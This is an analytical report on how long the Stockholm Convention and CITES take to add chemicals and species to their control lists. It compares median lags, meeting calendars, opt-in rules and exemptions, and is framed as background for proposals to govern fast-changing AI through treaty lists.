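# How long treaty listings take, and how fast AI changes in the meantime

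## What counts as the time from nomination to binding control?

A treaty list is the annex, appendix or schedule that names the items a treaty controls. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 agreement on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, has three such lists. Its parties (the states that have joined) must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and reduce the unintended release of those in Annex C. CITES, the 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, uses appendices. Appendix I covers species that face extinction and that trade affects or may affect, according to the treaty text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental agreements. Other treaties list narcotic drugs or chemical weapons.

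Negotiators leave a list open when they expect it to be incomplete. They agree once on a procedure and a set of criteria, and controls on particular items follow from those. The Stockholm negotiators started with twelve chemicals, and by 2023 the parties had added 22 more, according to Chasek (2025), in *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*. They could have made each addition an amendment of the treaty itself, but that is much harder, as the secretariat explains in the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments*. An amendment of the main text takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have formally accepted it, and then only for those that did. With today's 186 parties, that means 140 acceptances. Most states don't have to formally accept an addition to the annexes. Once the parties have adopted it, it binds every party that does not object within a year.

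The length of the listing procedure matters for any proposal to control artificial intelligence through a treaty list, because developers release new frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) several times a year. The measured length depends a good deal on which events count as the start and end of the procedure.

### Six dates

This example uses a hypothetical industrial chemical and a treaty structured like the Stockholm Convention, with an expert committee that meets every September and a decision meeting every second May.

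| Date | What happens | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| First public evidence | Researchers publish signs of harm | September, year 1 |
| Nomination | A state formally proposes the item | September, year 7 |
| Expert recommendation | The committee advises the states to list it | September, year 10 |
| Decision | The states adopt the listing | May, year 11 |
| Entry into force | The listing becomes a legal duty | November, year 12 |
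| National application | Domestic law carries out the duty | April, year 14 |

Only a party to the convention can nominate a chemical. Under Article 8 of the convention, in the text on InforMEA, the secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and passes it to the committee, which screens the chemical against fixed criteria, writes a risk profile and then evaluates possible control measures. Chasek estimates that each of the committee's three stages takes about a year, which gives the three years in the table. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the periodic meeting of all member states, makes the decision. According to Chasek, the experts determine whether and how the convention can control a substance, and the COP decides whether it should.

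The delay after the vote is longer than the one-year objection period because the year starts when the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty's records, here the UN Secretary-General) notifies the parties. The depositary's record, the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, gives the dates for HBCDD, a flame retardant used in polystyrene insulation. The COP adopted the listing in May 2013, the depositary sent the notice on 26 November 2013, and the listing took effect on 26 November 2014. The hypothetical case uses the same eighteen-month delay between adoption and effect.

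The recognition lag is the time from the first public evidence to nomination, six years in the table. The listing lag is the time from nomination to entry into force, and it has three parts:

listing lag = review time + waiting time for the decision meeting + entry-into-force period

For the hypothetical chemical, the total is 36 + 8 + 18 = 62 months, a little over five years. National application is the last step in the table, but it can happen earlier. Chasek notes that some restrictions on the original twelve chemicals were older than the convention.

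### Waiting for the next meeting

An item that has cleared expert review still has to wait for the COP. Such bodies usually meet every year or every second year, according to the Institut de Droit International (2023). Suppose a body meets every P months and items become ready at random, with every moment between two meetings equally likely. An item that becomes ready u months after the last meeting waits P − u months. Averaging over all values of u from 0 to P gives

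average wait = (1/P) ∫₀ᴾ (P − u) du = P/2

and an item that just misses a meeting waits the full P. A yearly meeting therefore adds six months on average and twelve at most. A meeting every second year adds twelve and 24, and one every third year adds eighteen and 36.

Under real treaties, the average wait tends to be longer than P/2. The Stockholm secretariat must send the text of a proposed listing to the parties at least six months before the meeting, so an item that becomes ready five months ahead has to wait for the next one. With a notice period of n months, the average wait rises to n + P/2 and the longest to n + P. For six months' notice and a two-year cycle, the average is eighteen months and the longest is thirty.

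Irregular meetings lengthen the average wait further. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) explains why with buses. A passenger who turns up at a random moment typically waits longer than half the average gap, because long gaps take up more of the day than short ones. If the gaps between meetings alternate between 12 and 36 months, the average gap is 24 months, but three-quarters of items become ready during a long gap and wait 18 months on average, while the rest wait an average of 6. The overall average wait is 15 months, compared with 12 if meetings were evenly spaced. The average wait can exceed the average gap if the gaps vary enough, as *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) points out. Stockholm listings arrive unevenly. The depositary sent out notices of new ones in December 2019, November 2022 and February 2024, leaving gaps of 35 and 15 months.

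P/2 assumes that items become ready at random times, which is a simplification. In the hypothetical case the committee can finish only in September, so an item waits eight months for the COP, or twenty if there is no COP the next year, for an average of fourteen. P/2 is best read as a benchmark for the delay added by the meeting calendar. For a treaty of this kind that delay is modest, because if the COP met every May, the average wait would be only six months shorter, out of a lag of more than five years. The Stockholm parties also set the interval between meetings themselves rather than having it fixed in law, and any party can call an extraordinary meeting if a third of the others support it.

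Review time also depends on the meeting schedule. The Stockholm committee meets once a year, so a disagreement that takes a week to surface delays the review by at least twelve months.

Most of the wait for a CITES listing comes before nomination. LEXMEA's *CITES Convention (1973, as amended)* requires a government to submit its proposal at least 150 days before the meeting that will vote on it. A government that misses the deadline will normally hold the proposal until the next meeting, and that delay counts towards the recognition lag. This is partly why a CITES listing can look fast next to a Stockholm listing.

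### Why one listing binds states on different dates

Most Stockholm parties are under an opt-out rule, so a listing binds them unless they object in time. CITES works the same way with a shorter period. Its listings take effect 90 days after the meeting for all parties except those that enter a reservation, according to the text reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Appendices I and II To The Convention On International Trade*. A reservation is a state's formal statement excluding itself from part of a treaty. A CITES party that makes one is treated as a non-member for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation. The Stockholm Convention forbids reservations, but a party's notice that it cannot accept a listing has much the same effect for that chemical.

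Under an opt-in rule, a listing binds a state only after that state accepts it. A state can choose this rule when it joins the Stockholm Convention, and according to the United Nations record, eighteen parties have done so, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. A listing takes effect for each of them on the ninetieth day after it deposits its acceptance, which it is not obliged to do. The United States signed the convention in 2001 but never ratified it, so no listing binds it.

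The first additions to the Stockholm annexes show how far apart the dates can be. The depositary notified the parties of these additions on 26 August 2009. The binding dates below follow from the dates of deposit or withdrawal in the same record.

| Party | Route | Binding from | Years after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parties | No objection | August 2010 | 1.0 |
| Canada | Opt-in | April 2011 | 1.6 |
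| China | Opt-in | March 2014 | 4.6 |
| New Zealand | Opt-out, later withdrawn | December 2016 | 7.3 |
| Russia (some of the chemicals) | Opt-in | March 2017 | 7.6 |
| India (some of the chemicals) | Opt-in | March 2021 | 11.6 |
| Bangladesh | Opt-in | February 2023 | 13.4 |

The record contains no acceptance of these listings by Australia. Later additions have had a similar spread in binding dates across parties. For example, the listing of PFOA, a chemical in some firefighting foams, bound most parties in December 2020 but Japan only in February 2025.

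A party may refuse a listing simply because its own law is not ready. Two days before the HBCDD listing took effect, the European Union told the depositary that its existing rules on the chemical conflicted with the decision and that it would accept in August 2015. The new measures had not cleared its internal procedures by then, and it withdrew its objection in April 2016, seventeen months after the listing had bound most other parties. The European Commission (2003) had anticipated such delays when it proposed joining the convention. It wanted a duty to notify non-acceptance whenever EU law had not been updated within the year, to avoid a breach. For such a party, slow domestic lawmaking also delays the date on which the listing binds it internationally.

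A state can stay out under either rule, so the default probably matters more than the formal freedom to choose. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues from observed state behaviour that the framing of such choices strongly affects what states commit to. The Stockholm record is consistent with that view but cannot prove it, because the states that chose opt-in may have been reluctant to begin with.

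Some treaties let a large enough group of parties block a change for everyone. Under the amended 1998 regional protocol on persistent organic pollutants (UK government, 2024), a state likewise has a year to object to certain changes, but a change takes effect for no one if sixteen or more parties withhold acceptance.

### What is hard to measure

The start date is the weakest part of this measure. A nomination leaves a dated document, but "first public evidence" could mean the first worrying paper, the first review or the first official warning. A study of CITES by Frank and Wilcove in *Science* (2019) took its start date from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of threatened species. European Scientist's *delays in wildlife trade bans are placing hundreds of species at risk* reports that 36% of the species in the study had CITES protection before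 they reached the Red List. For those species the lag is negative, which reflects the choice of start date more than the speed of CITES.

Leaving out unfinished cases biases the average downwards. Suppose three of five nominations became binding after four, five and six years, while the other two are still pending after nine and twelve. The finished cases average five years. Including the pending ones at their present age raises the average to 7.2 years, and even that is too low because their waits are still growing. The median is safer here because it is six years whatever happens to the last two. One pending case is a group of brominated dioxins and furans, which are toxic by-products of processes such as waste burning. The Stockholm committee passed them through screening in September 2024, but a year later its members could not agree on the risk profile and deferred it, as the Earth Negotiations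 Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) records.

Items that no state nominates have no listing lag, so they are missing from the statistics. The University of Chicago's *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process* reports that 28% of the 958 species in Frank and Wilcove's study had no CITES protection, although all were threatened by international trade. Success rates can also leave out failures. The Stockholm COP has listed every chemical that its committee has recommended, but that record excludes any proposals that fail in committee or never reach it.

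Exemptions can also let a listed item stay in use. A Stockholm exemption for a particular use expires five years after the listing takes effect, unless the party sets an earlier date, and the COP can extend it by up to five more years. In the hypothetical case, a use with an extended exemption could continue until year 22, more than fifteen years after nomination. Governments also add exemptions late. At its 2025 meeting, the COP granted more exemptions for three newly listed chemicals than the committee had recommended, and it opened a new one for UV-328, a plastics additive that was already listed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that when the committee met in Rome later that year, committee member Timo Seppälä said some of these requests came from countries that had reviewed their own uses only after the committee made its recommendation.

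From here on, "listing lag" means the time from nomination to entry into force for states that did not object. Both dates are on the public record, and neither depends on how nearly two hundred legislatures work. This measure makes the system look better than it is, because several of the largest states are bound later or not at all. Other intervals, such as from nomination to vote or from entry into force to the end of an exemption, are labeled separately.

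## How long does the Stockholm Convention take to list a chemical?

The 22 chemicals that the Stockholm parties added between 2009 and 2023 took a median of 65 months to list, or nearly five and a half years. The fastest four took a little over four years and the slowest took twelve and a half. Most of the variation comes from the meeting calendar. Disputes in the expert committee delayed only a few chemicals, but delayed one of them by eight years.

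### From nomination to legal effect

A party that nominates a chemical must supply evidence that the chemical meets the criteria in Annex D of the convention, which cover whether it persists, builds up in living tissue, travels long distances and does harm. A half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil, for example, counts as persistence. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC), whose 31 experts come from governments in all five UN regions, checks the nomination against these criteria at its next annual meeting.

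If the chemical passes, a working group spends the next year drafting a risk profile under Annex E. The committee uses it to decide whether the chemical is likely to do significant harm far from where it was made or used, and so warrants global action. Under Article 8, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop a proposal at this stage. The risk management evaluation under Annex F takes another year and covers substitutes, costs and uses that may need an exemption.

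The committee and the COP both aim for consensus and can vote as a last resort. To pass a decision by vote, the committee needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the COP needs three-quarters of the parties present and voting. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee moved endosulfan, an insecticide, through all three stages by majority vote.

The committee meets for about a week a year, so even an uncontested review takes more than two years. Much of the work happens between meetings, when governments, companies and campaign groups send in data and comment on drafts. The secretariat adds little delay to this work. The committee's January 2022 meeting closed on a Friday, and the secretariat sent out the request for information the following Tuesday, as its *Invitation for information following the decisions adopted by the Persistent Organic Pollutants* (BRS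 Secretariat, 2022) shows.

### PFOA, PFHxS and UV-328

PFOA and PFHxS are PFAS, a large group of fluorinated chemicals that resist water, grease and heat. Manufacturers used PFOA to make non-stick coatings, and both chemicals were used in firefighting foams. UV-328 protects plastics from sunlight. Governments usually submit nominations in late spring or early summer, ahead of the autumn committee meeting, so the lags below start in June of the nomination year. Any single lag can be off by a month or two as a result.

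| Step | PFOA | PFHxS | UV-328 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | 2015, by the EU | 2017, by Norway | 2020, by Switzerland |
| Screening passed | October 2015 | October 2017 | January 2021 |
| Risk profile adopted | September 2016 | September 2018 | January 2022 |
| Final recommendation | September 2018 | October 2019 | September 2022 |
| COP decision | May 2019 | June 2022 | May 2023 |
| Entry into force | December 2020 | November 2023 | February 2025 |
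| Listing lag | 66 months | 77 months | 56 months |

PFOA spent an extra year in committee. In October 2017 the committee recommended listing it but left some exemptions open, which it settled in September 2018. The extra year didn't delay the listing, because the next COP wasn't until 2019.

The review of PFHxS was almost a year shorter than PFOA's, and the committee recommended no exemptions. The listing still took eleven months longer because of the pandemic. The COP normally meets every two years, and after its spring 2019 meeting the next was due in spring 2021. It held only an online session that year, which adopted an interim budget and left new decisions to a face-to-face session in 2022, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Call for information in follow-up to the online segment*. PFHxS waited 32 months between recommendation and vote. About thirteen of those months were due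 to the pandemic, and without them its lag would have been 64 months, close to the median.

The pandemic also pushed two committee meetings from autumn into the following January, but this had no lasting effect. The committee returned to its September date in 2022, eight months after the previous meeting, and finished UV-328 in time for the 2023 COP. The COP would have voted on it then even if there had been no pandemic.

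### The chemicals added since 2009

The table groups chemicals that share the same dates.

| Chemicals | Nominated | COP decision | In force | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindane, chlordecone, hexabromobiphenyl, pentaBDE, PFOS | 2005 | May 2009 | August 2010 | 62 |
| Alpha-HCH, beta-HCH, octaBDE, pentachlorobenzene | 2006 | May 2009 | August 2010 | 50 |
| Endosulfan | 2007 | April 2011 | October 2012 | 64 |
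| HBCDD | 2008 | May 2013 | November 2014 | 77 |
| Pentachlorophenol, chlorinated naphthalenes, hexachlorobutadiene | 2011 | May 2015 | December 2016 | 66 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | May 2017 | December 2018 | 150 |
| DecaBDE | 2013 | May 2017 | December 2018 | 66 |
| Dicofol | 2013 | May 2019 | December 2020 | 90 |
| PFOA | 2015 | May 2019 | December 2020 | 66 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | June 2022 | November 2023 | 77 |
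| Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | May 2023 | February 2025 | 68 |
| UV-328 | 2020 | May 2023 | February 2025 | 56 |
| Chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, long-chain PFCAs | 2021 | May 2025 | 2026 or 2027 (estimate) | 62 to 68 (estimate) |

The estimate in the last row is based on earlier listings, which took effect 15 to 21 months after the vote. At that pace, a listing voted on in May 2025 would take effect between August 2026 and February 2027. Including these three chemicals would put the median between 62 and 66 months.

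The 22 completed cases are not independent, because the COP decided them all at eight meetings and nine of the chemicals came from the first. If each row of the table is counted once, so that the large early groups weigh no more than the others, the median is 66 months. The average for the 22 chemicals is 68 months, pulled up by the chlorinated paraffins.

### Why the calendar explains most of the lag

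Suppose a state nominates a chemical in June of year Y and the review goes smoothly. The three committee stages fall in the autumns of Y, Y + 1 and Y + 2. The COP normally meets in the spring of odd-numbered years. If Y is even, the vote comes in the spring of Y + 3, about 35 months after nomination. If Y is odd, there is no COP that spring and the vote comes a year later, after 47 months. The time from vote to legal effect then has to be added:

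even year: 35 + (15 to 21) = 50 to 56 months

odd year: 47 + (15 to 21) = 62 to 68 months

Eighteen of the 22 chemicals reached the COP at the earliest meeting this timetable allows, and so did the three from 2025. UV-328 was fast partly because Switzerland nominated it in an even year. The four chemicals nominated in 2006 were six months faster still, because the depositary sent the 2009 notices sooner.

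A chemical nominated in an odd year can lose a year in committee without any effect on its final listing date. This happened to PFOA and has since happened to others. In January 2021 the committee held back Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, for a year because members disagreed about the evidence that it causes harm. Methoxychlor, a pesticide nominated the same year as Dechlorane Plus, was not held back, yet the COP listed both in May 2023. The committee also deferred the pesticide chlorpyrifos in September 2022. The two groups of industrial chemicals nominated alongside it moved ahead, but the committee then spent the extra year refining its recommendations on them, as the Stockholm Convention's *Outcomes of the 20th meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) records. All three were ready for the 2025 COP.

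Chemicals nominated in an even year have no such slack. Norway nominated the flame retardant HBCDD in 2008, but the committee didn't screen it until 2009. Because of that one-year delay, HBCDD missed the 2011 COP and its listing had to wait two more years, until the 2013 COP.

Besides HBCDD and PFHxS, only two chemicals were listed later than the earliest possible COP. Dicofol, a pesticide, was delayed by a year at screening and another at the risk profile. The first delay did not postpone its listing, but the second postponed it by two years. The extreme case is short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which industry used in metalworking fluids and as plasticizers. The committee agreed to draft a risk profile in 2006 but did not adopt one until 2015, so that stage took nine of the twelve and a half years. The evaluation of control measures, when the committee formally considers economic interests,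 then took one year.

Committee review is normally the longest part of the delay. For the eight most recently nominated chemicals that the COP has listed, from PFOA onward, review took 27 to 39 months, counting to the final recommendation. The COP listed six of them eight months after that recommendation, methoxychlor after 16 months and PFHxS after 32. The committee recommended listing methoxychlor in January 2022, less than five months before the delayed COP in June, so under the six-month notice rule it had to wait until the 2023 meeting.

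Of the 15 to 21 months from vote to legal effect, three to nine passed before the depositary sent out its notice.

These figures omit some chemicals, including siloxanes, a silicon-based group that the European Union stepped back from nominating, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### What happened before the nomination

PFOA's recognition lag was much longer than its listing lag. In 1976 the American researchers Warren Guy, Donald Taves and Wallace Brey reported organic fluorine compounds in the blood of ordinary people and suggested PFOA might be one of them. In the late 1970s the American company 3M, the main producer, found such compounds in the blood of its own workers. The EU nominated PFOA in 2015, 39 years after the 1976 paper. The recognition lag is still 15 years if counted from May 2000, when 3M announced it would stop making PFOA and related chemicals.

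Production continued despite that withdrawal. DuPont, which had bought PFOA from 3M, began making its own in 2002. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency persuaded eight large companies to cut their PFOA emissions and the PFOA content of their products by 95% by 2010, and to work toward eliminating both by 2015. The companies met these goals, but the program didn't cover producers in China, where production grew. A voluntary phase-out can remove much of a chemical years before a treaty does, as long as a few firms control the supply and new ones don't replace them.

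Some governments also restricted chemicals before the treaty did. The EU adopted a restriction on PFOA in June 2017, while the committee was still reviewing the chemical. The rule applied from July 2020, five months before the global listing took effect. The EU ended its approval of chlorpyrifos as a pesticide in January 2020 and nominated it for listing the following year. A government that has already restricted a chemical has the evidence for a nomination and little to lose from a global ban. These cases therefore probably make the listing procedure look easier than it would be for something that no major state had yet controlled.

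Manufacturers have also had time to move to close relatives of a listed chemical. The COP has listed four groups of PFAS: PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019, PFHxS in 2022 and long-chain PFCAs in 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention's page on these substances. Twenty years passed between the first nomination and the last vote. The COP also listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2017 and medium-chain ones, which had replaced them in many uses, in 2025.

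The parties have responded by listing groups instead of single molecules. The listing for PFOA also covers its salts and related compounds, and the secretariat keeps an "indicative list" of substances that meet the definition. The legal duty comes from the definition, so a newly invented substance can fall under the ban without a new nomination. This leaves regulators and companies less certain about which substances are covered. At the committee's October 2025 meeting, members found overlaps among the lists for three PFAS groups, and the Chinese member, Xuezhi Xiao, questioned whether such lists have a clear legal status.

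### How exemptions postpone the effect

Some exemptions last longer than the whole listing procedure. Sweden nominated PFOS in 2005, and the COP has allowed South Korea to keep using it in firefighting foams until June 2030. One PFOA exemption covers a related compound that drug companies need as an intermediate in making inhalers. It can run until 2036, and seven parties have registered for it.

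Even a long exemption may cause little pollution. An association of drug manufacturers told the committee in 2025 that this process releases less than six grams of the compound into the environment. That is the industry's own estimate, but it is plausible for a use confined to a few sites. Exemptions for widely used products are harder to contain. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins have so many uses that industry has trouble tracing them through its own supply chains. Their listing applies only above a concentration of 3% by weight. Committee members recalled that the parties set this threshold to make the amendment easier to ratify. The COP is to review the threshold at its fourteenth meeting and the exemptions at its fifteenth, which would be in 2029 and 2031 on a two-year cycle.

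According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of the extra exemptions the COP granted in 2025 covered uses that the committee had not known about or had examined and judged unnecessary. Defense uses were among those discovered late. IPEN, an international network of campaign groups against toxic chemicals, complained that parties had added exemptions "just in case". An American observer replied that the treaty doesn't require a party to justify an exemption, and that stopping most production in the long run matters more than removing every small use.

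UV-328 shows a possible drawback of a fast review. Two years after listing it, the COP added an exemption for its use in aerospace sealants. An aerospace industry association told the committee that the Annex F stage was too short. Finnish member Seppälä and a Canadian observer saw benefits in allowing two years for that stage for some chemicals.

More time may not bring out the missing information, though. Representatives of the car, aerospace and medical device industries said that many of their suppliers don't disclose what is in their products until the law requires it. Xiao made a similar point from the government side, saying that data are easier to collect after a chemical is regulated. If so, some late exemptions are unavoidable, and a longer review would delay the ban without preventing those exemptions.

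In February 2026, nine months after the COP's decision, South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment (2026) gave companies 30 days to explain why they needed exemptions for newly listed chemicals. Companies that follow the process can prepare much earlier. In Mondaq's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*, lawyers advise clients to check their supply chains and assess the case for exemptions while the two flame retardants are still at the nomination stage. The years of review therefore give industry time to find substitutes and to build a case for continued use.

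### The 2025 deadlock and the 2026 meeting

In October 2025 the committee had only one chemical group to decide on, the brominated dioxins and furans that Switzerland had proposed. Several members expected an easy discussion because no one trades in these by-products, and most of their sources could be controlled with the measures used for chlorinated dioxins, which have been listed since 2001.

The lack of commercial interest also meant that few people had studied these substances. Up to 4,200 variants are possible, but measurements exist for only some. The draft risk profile filled many of the gaps by "read-across", inferring the toxicity of one substance from that of a similar one. Xiao called the evidence fragmented. He and the Indian member, Amit Raj, wanted stronger proof that the amounts reaching remote regions do harm there. Xiao also argued that extra monitoring would be expensive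 and add little, since existing controls already covered these substances.

Most of the other members thought the evidence was good enough. Seppälä pointed out that the convention requires harm to human health or the environment, so either is enough. Long-serving members said it is almost impossible to trace harm in a remote place to a chemical's long-range transport, and one could recall only a single listed chemical with conclusive evidence of this kind. The committee has usually established each property separately and inferred the rest. Under the stricter standard, many earlier listings might have failed at the same stage.

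The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, proposed a compromise in which the committee would adopt the profile, keep collecting data and revise the profile later if necessary. Fifteen members spoke in favor. Xiao refused to adopt the profile and opposed any vote, and the committee deferred the decision for a year. It could have voted, as it had on endosulfan, but fifteen votes would not have been enough if all 30 members present had voted. Some participants suspected that the real concern was plastics, because restricting the brominated flame retardants in plastics is one way to reduce these dioxins.

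Switzerland's proposal had passed screening in September 2024, an even year, which left no spare time before the 2027 COP. Because of the one-year deferral, it will miss that meeting, which runs from 19 to 30 April in Panama, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties*. No other chemical was far enough along to take its place, so the 2027 meeting will be the first since 2009 at which the parties have no new chemical to add.

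The committee's next meeting was scheduled for 21 to 25 September 2026 in Rome. Its agenda included a revised risk profile for the brominated dioxins and new nominations of two flame retardants common in plastics, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. Norway nominated DBDPE and the EU nominated TBPH, which manufacturers have used to replace flame retardants that the convention already bans. As of 25 November 2026, the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* still gave the agenda but not the decisions, so the outcome is unclear.

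The committee can finish the remaining stage for the dioxins in 2027 if it adopted their profile in September 2026, or in 2028 if it deferred the profile once more. Either way, the COP can vote on them in 2029. The new flame retardants need to pass a stage in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028 to reach the 2029 COP, and one lost year would move the vote to 2031. Even without a lost year, a ban on either would take effect between the middle of 2030 and early 2031.

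## How long does CITES take to protect a species from trade?

CITES usually takes a little over eight months to protect a species once a government has proposed it, compared with a median of 65 months for a chemical under the Stockholm Convention. But many species have waited ten years or more for protection after scientists identified trade as a threat, and nearly all of that time passed before a government made a successful proposal.

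### What the three appendices control

The treaty has applied since July 1975 and now covers about 40,900 species, most of them plants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). Governments can list whole groups at once, such as the orchid family, which accounts for about 28,000 species, according to *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* (Challender, Cremona and colleagues, 2023).

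Appendix I lists nearly 1,100 species in danger of extinction, and parties may not allow international commercial trade in them. Appendix II lists about 37,000. These can still be traded under permits, but the exporting country must declare that the trade does not harm wild populations and that the specimens are legal. Appendix III is for species that one country already regulates at home and for which it wants other countries' help.

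All three apply only to international trade, which the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (Centre for International Law, 1973) defines as export, re-export, import and "introduction from the sea". A listing does not directly restrict local and national use, which threatens about four times as many species as international trade does, according to Challender and colleagues.

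### The rules for adding a species

Any party can propose a change to Appendix I or II by submitting it at least 150 days before the meeting. The secretariat consults the other parties and must circulate their responses at least 30 days before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of those present and voting. Adopted listings take effect 90 days after the meeting.

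CITES has scientific committees for animals and plants, but a proposal does not need their approval. The proposing government gathers the data on population and trade before filing the proposal. Under the Stockholm Convention, much of the equivalent work happens after nomination, which partly explains the difference in listing lag between the two treaties.

CoPs take place every two to three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, though recent gaps have been nearer three years or longer. The UK government's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2024) gives the dates below for the 2013 to 2022 meetings.

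| Meeting | Dates | Listings in force | Months since previous CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoP16, Bangkok | 3–14 March 2013 | 12 June 2013 | |
| CoP17, Johannesburg | 24 September – 4 October 2016 | 2 January 2017 | 43 |
| CoP18, Geneva | 17–28 August 2019 | 26 November 2019 | 35 |
| CoP19, Panama City | 14–25 November 2022 | 23 February 2023 | 39 |
| CoP20, Samarkand | 24 November – 5 December 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 36 |

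A proposal filed on the last possible day takes about 250 days to become binding, which includes 150 days before the meeting, the meeting itself, and 90 days after it. The 2019 meeting was postponed from May, so a proposal filed 150 days before the original date took about eleven months.

The treaty also has a postal procedure for use between meetings. The secretariat circulates a proposal and then its own recommendations, and parties have 60 days to comment. The secretariat then circulates the comments, and if no party objects within 30 days, the listing takes effect 90 days later. These periods add up to 180 days, plus the time the secretariat needs between steps.

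A single objection forces a postal vote, which can add up to 60 days. At least half of the 185 parties, or 93, must reply in that time, or the proposal goes to the next CoP. Adoption again requires a two-thirds majority. The postal route is little faster than filing a proposal just before a CoP deadline, but it could save years for a proposal that has just missed one. Most species added since the treaty began were added at CoPs, according to Challender and colleagues.

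An Appendix III listing is faster still because it needs no vote. A country notifies the secretariat, the secretariat notifies the parties, and the listing takes effect 90 days later. In one case the UK government recorded, the notice went out on 20 February 2023 and the listing applied from 21 May. However, the protection is weaker, because other countries check documents at the border but do not have to stop the trade.

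### The okapi, from proposal to ban

The okapi is a forest relative of the giraffe that lives only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country's government proposed listing the species in Appendix I in 2025.

| Date | Step | Days since deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Deadline for proposals | 0 |
| 4 July 2025 | Secretariat circulates the list and invites comments | 7 |
| 24 November 2025 | CoP20 opens in Samarkand | 150 |
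| 28 or 29 November 2025 | Committee agrees to the listing | 154 or 155 |
| 4 or 5 December 2025 | Full conference adopts it | 160 or 161 |
| 5 March 2026 | Ban takes effect | 251 |

The first two dates are in CITES's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025), and the last is in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026). If the Congolese government filed before the deadline, the true lag is slightly longer than 251 days.

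The okapi was an easy case. The only country where it lives wanted the ban and already fully protected it under national law, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society (2025). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) explained that the American government supported the proposal because the species met the biological criteria. Japan opposed it but did not block consensus.

Other proposals at the same meeting met more resistance. Tajikistan and Israel wanted the striped hyena in Appendix I, but the committee's vote of 75 to 47 in favor was only 61%, short of two-thirds. A few days later Tajikistan asked the full conference for an Appendix II listing instead, and the parties agreed by consensus. A proposal from Mexico and Bolivia to put rattlesnakes in Appendix II lost by 46 votes to 66. Unless a party tries the postal procedure, the rattlesnakes must wait for the next CoP. Such defeats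 are fairly uncommon. At CoP19 the parties adopted 46 of 52 proposals.

The parties can also choose a later start date. In Samarkand they put four European water frogs, the tope shark and the golden sandfish (a sea cucumber) in Appendix II, but only from 5 June 2027, which is just over 23 months after the filing deadline. The sponsors of the frog proposal asked for the delay when they filed, while Brazil added the tope shark's at the meeting. The extra fifteen months were a political choice, because under the treaty's own timetable both listings would have taken effect in March 2026.

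### Trade ahead of a ban

Traders have months of warning between a proposal and a ban, and *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*, argued that this warning can increase trade in the species the ban is meant to protect. According to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, the commentary reported that CITES needs 240 to 420 days to implement a ban, and that trade tends to rise in that period as traders try to beat the deadline. The lower figure is close to the okapi's 251 days, and the upper one is longer than the normal timetable at any of the last five CoPs.

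Conservationists had worried since 1985 that moving a species to a stricter appendix could make it more valuable, but Rivalan and colleagues were the first to test the idea widely. Prices may also rise after a ban. The Philippine Star (2007) reported that the price of rhino horn on the South Korean market rose by 400% in the two years after CITES banned the trade, and that poaching of black rhinos increased. This is one product in one market, and the increase came after the ban, so it is weak evidence for a rush before a ban.

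The finding about imports is more relevant, but it covers only legal imports. The researchers also said that field work was still needed to learn how such spikes affect wild populations, according to an announcement that The Student Zone (2007) reposted. Some of the rise before a ban might have happened anyway, because governments are more likely to propose a species when trade in it is already growing. A stronger test would compare each proposed species with a similar one that nobody had proposed.

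Two later studies looked at what happens after a listing. *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife* combined a large database of vertebrate populations with the history of CITES listings. Populations grew by 20% after their species entered CITES, and the effect came from countries with thorough enforcement. The other study, reported by Emory University (2022), found that trade bans helped mammals but were associated with a worse outcome for reptiles. Neither result rules out a rush before the ban, but the first suggests that any such rush has not cancelled the benefit of listing for vertebrates in countries that enforce the rules.

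Rivalan wanted CITES to shorten the listing process, and he and his colleagues called for extra care with permits and quotas in the meantime. The parties are still discussing how to handle these months, which the secretariat calls "periods of transition". In March 2025 the secretariat used CITES's *Implications of the transfer of a species from one Appendix to another* (2025) to invite comments on draft guidance. At CoP20 the parties sent the draft back to their Standing Committee for more work before the next CoP.

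A deferred start date gives traders more warning. The risk that they will rush to trade before the listing takes effect is probably smaller for the frogs and the tope shark than it would be under a ban, because Appendix II lets trade continue with permits.

### The wait before a proposal

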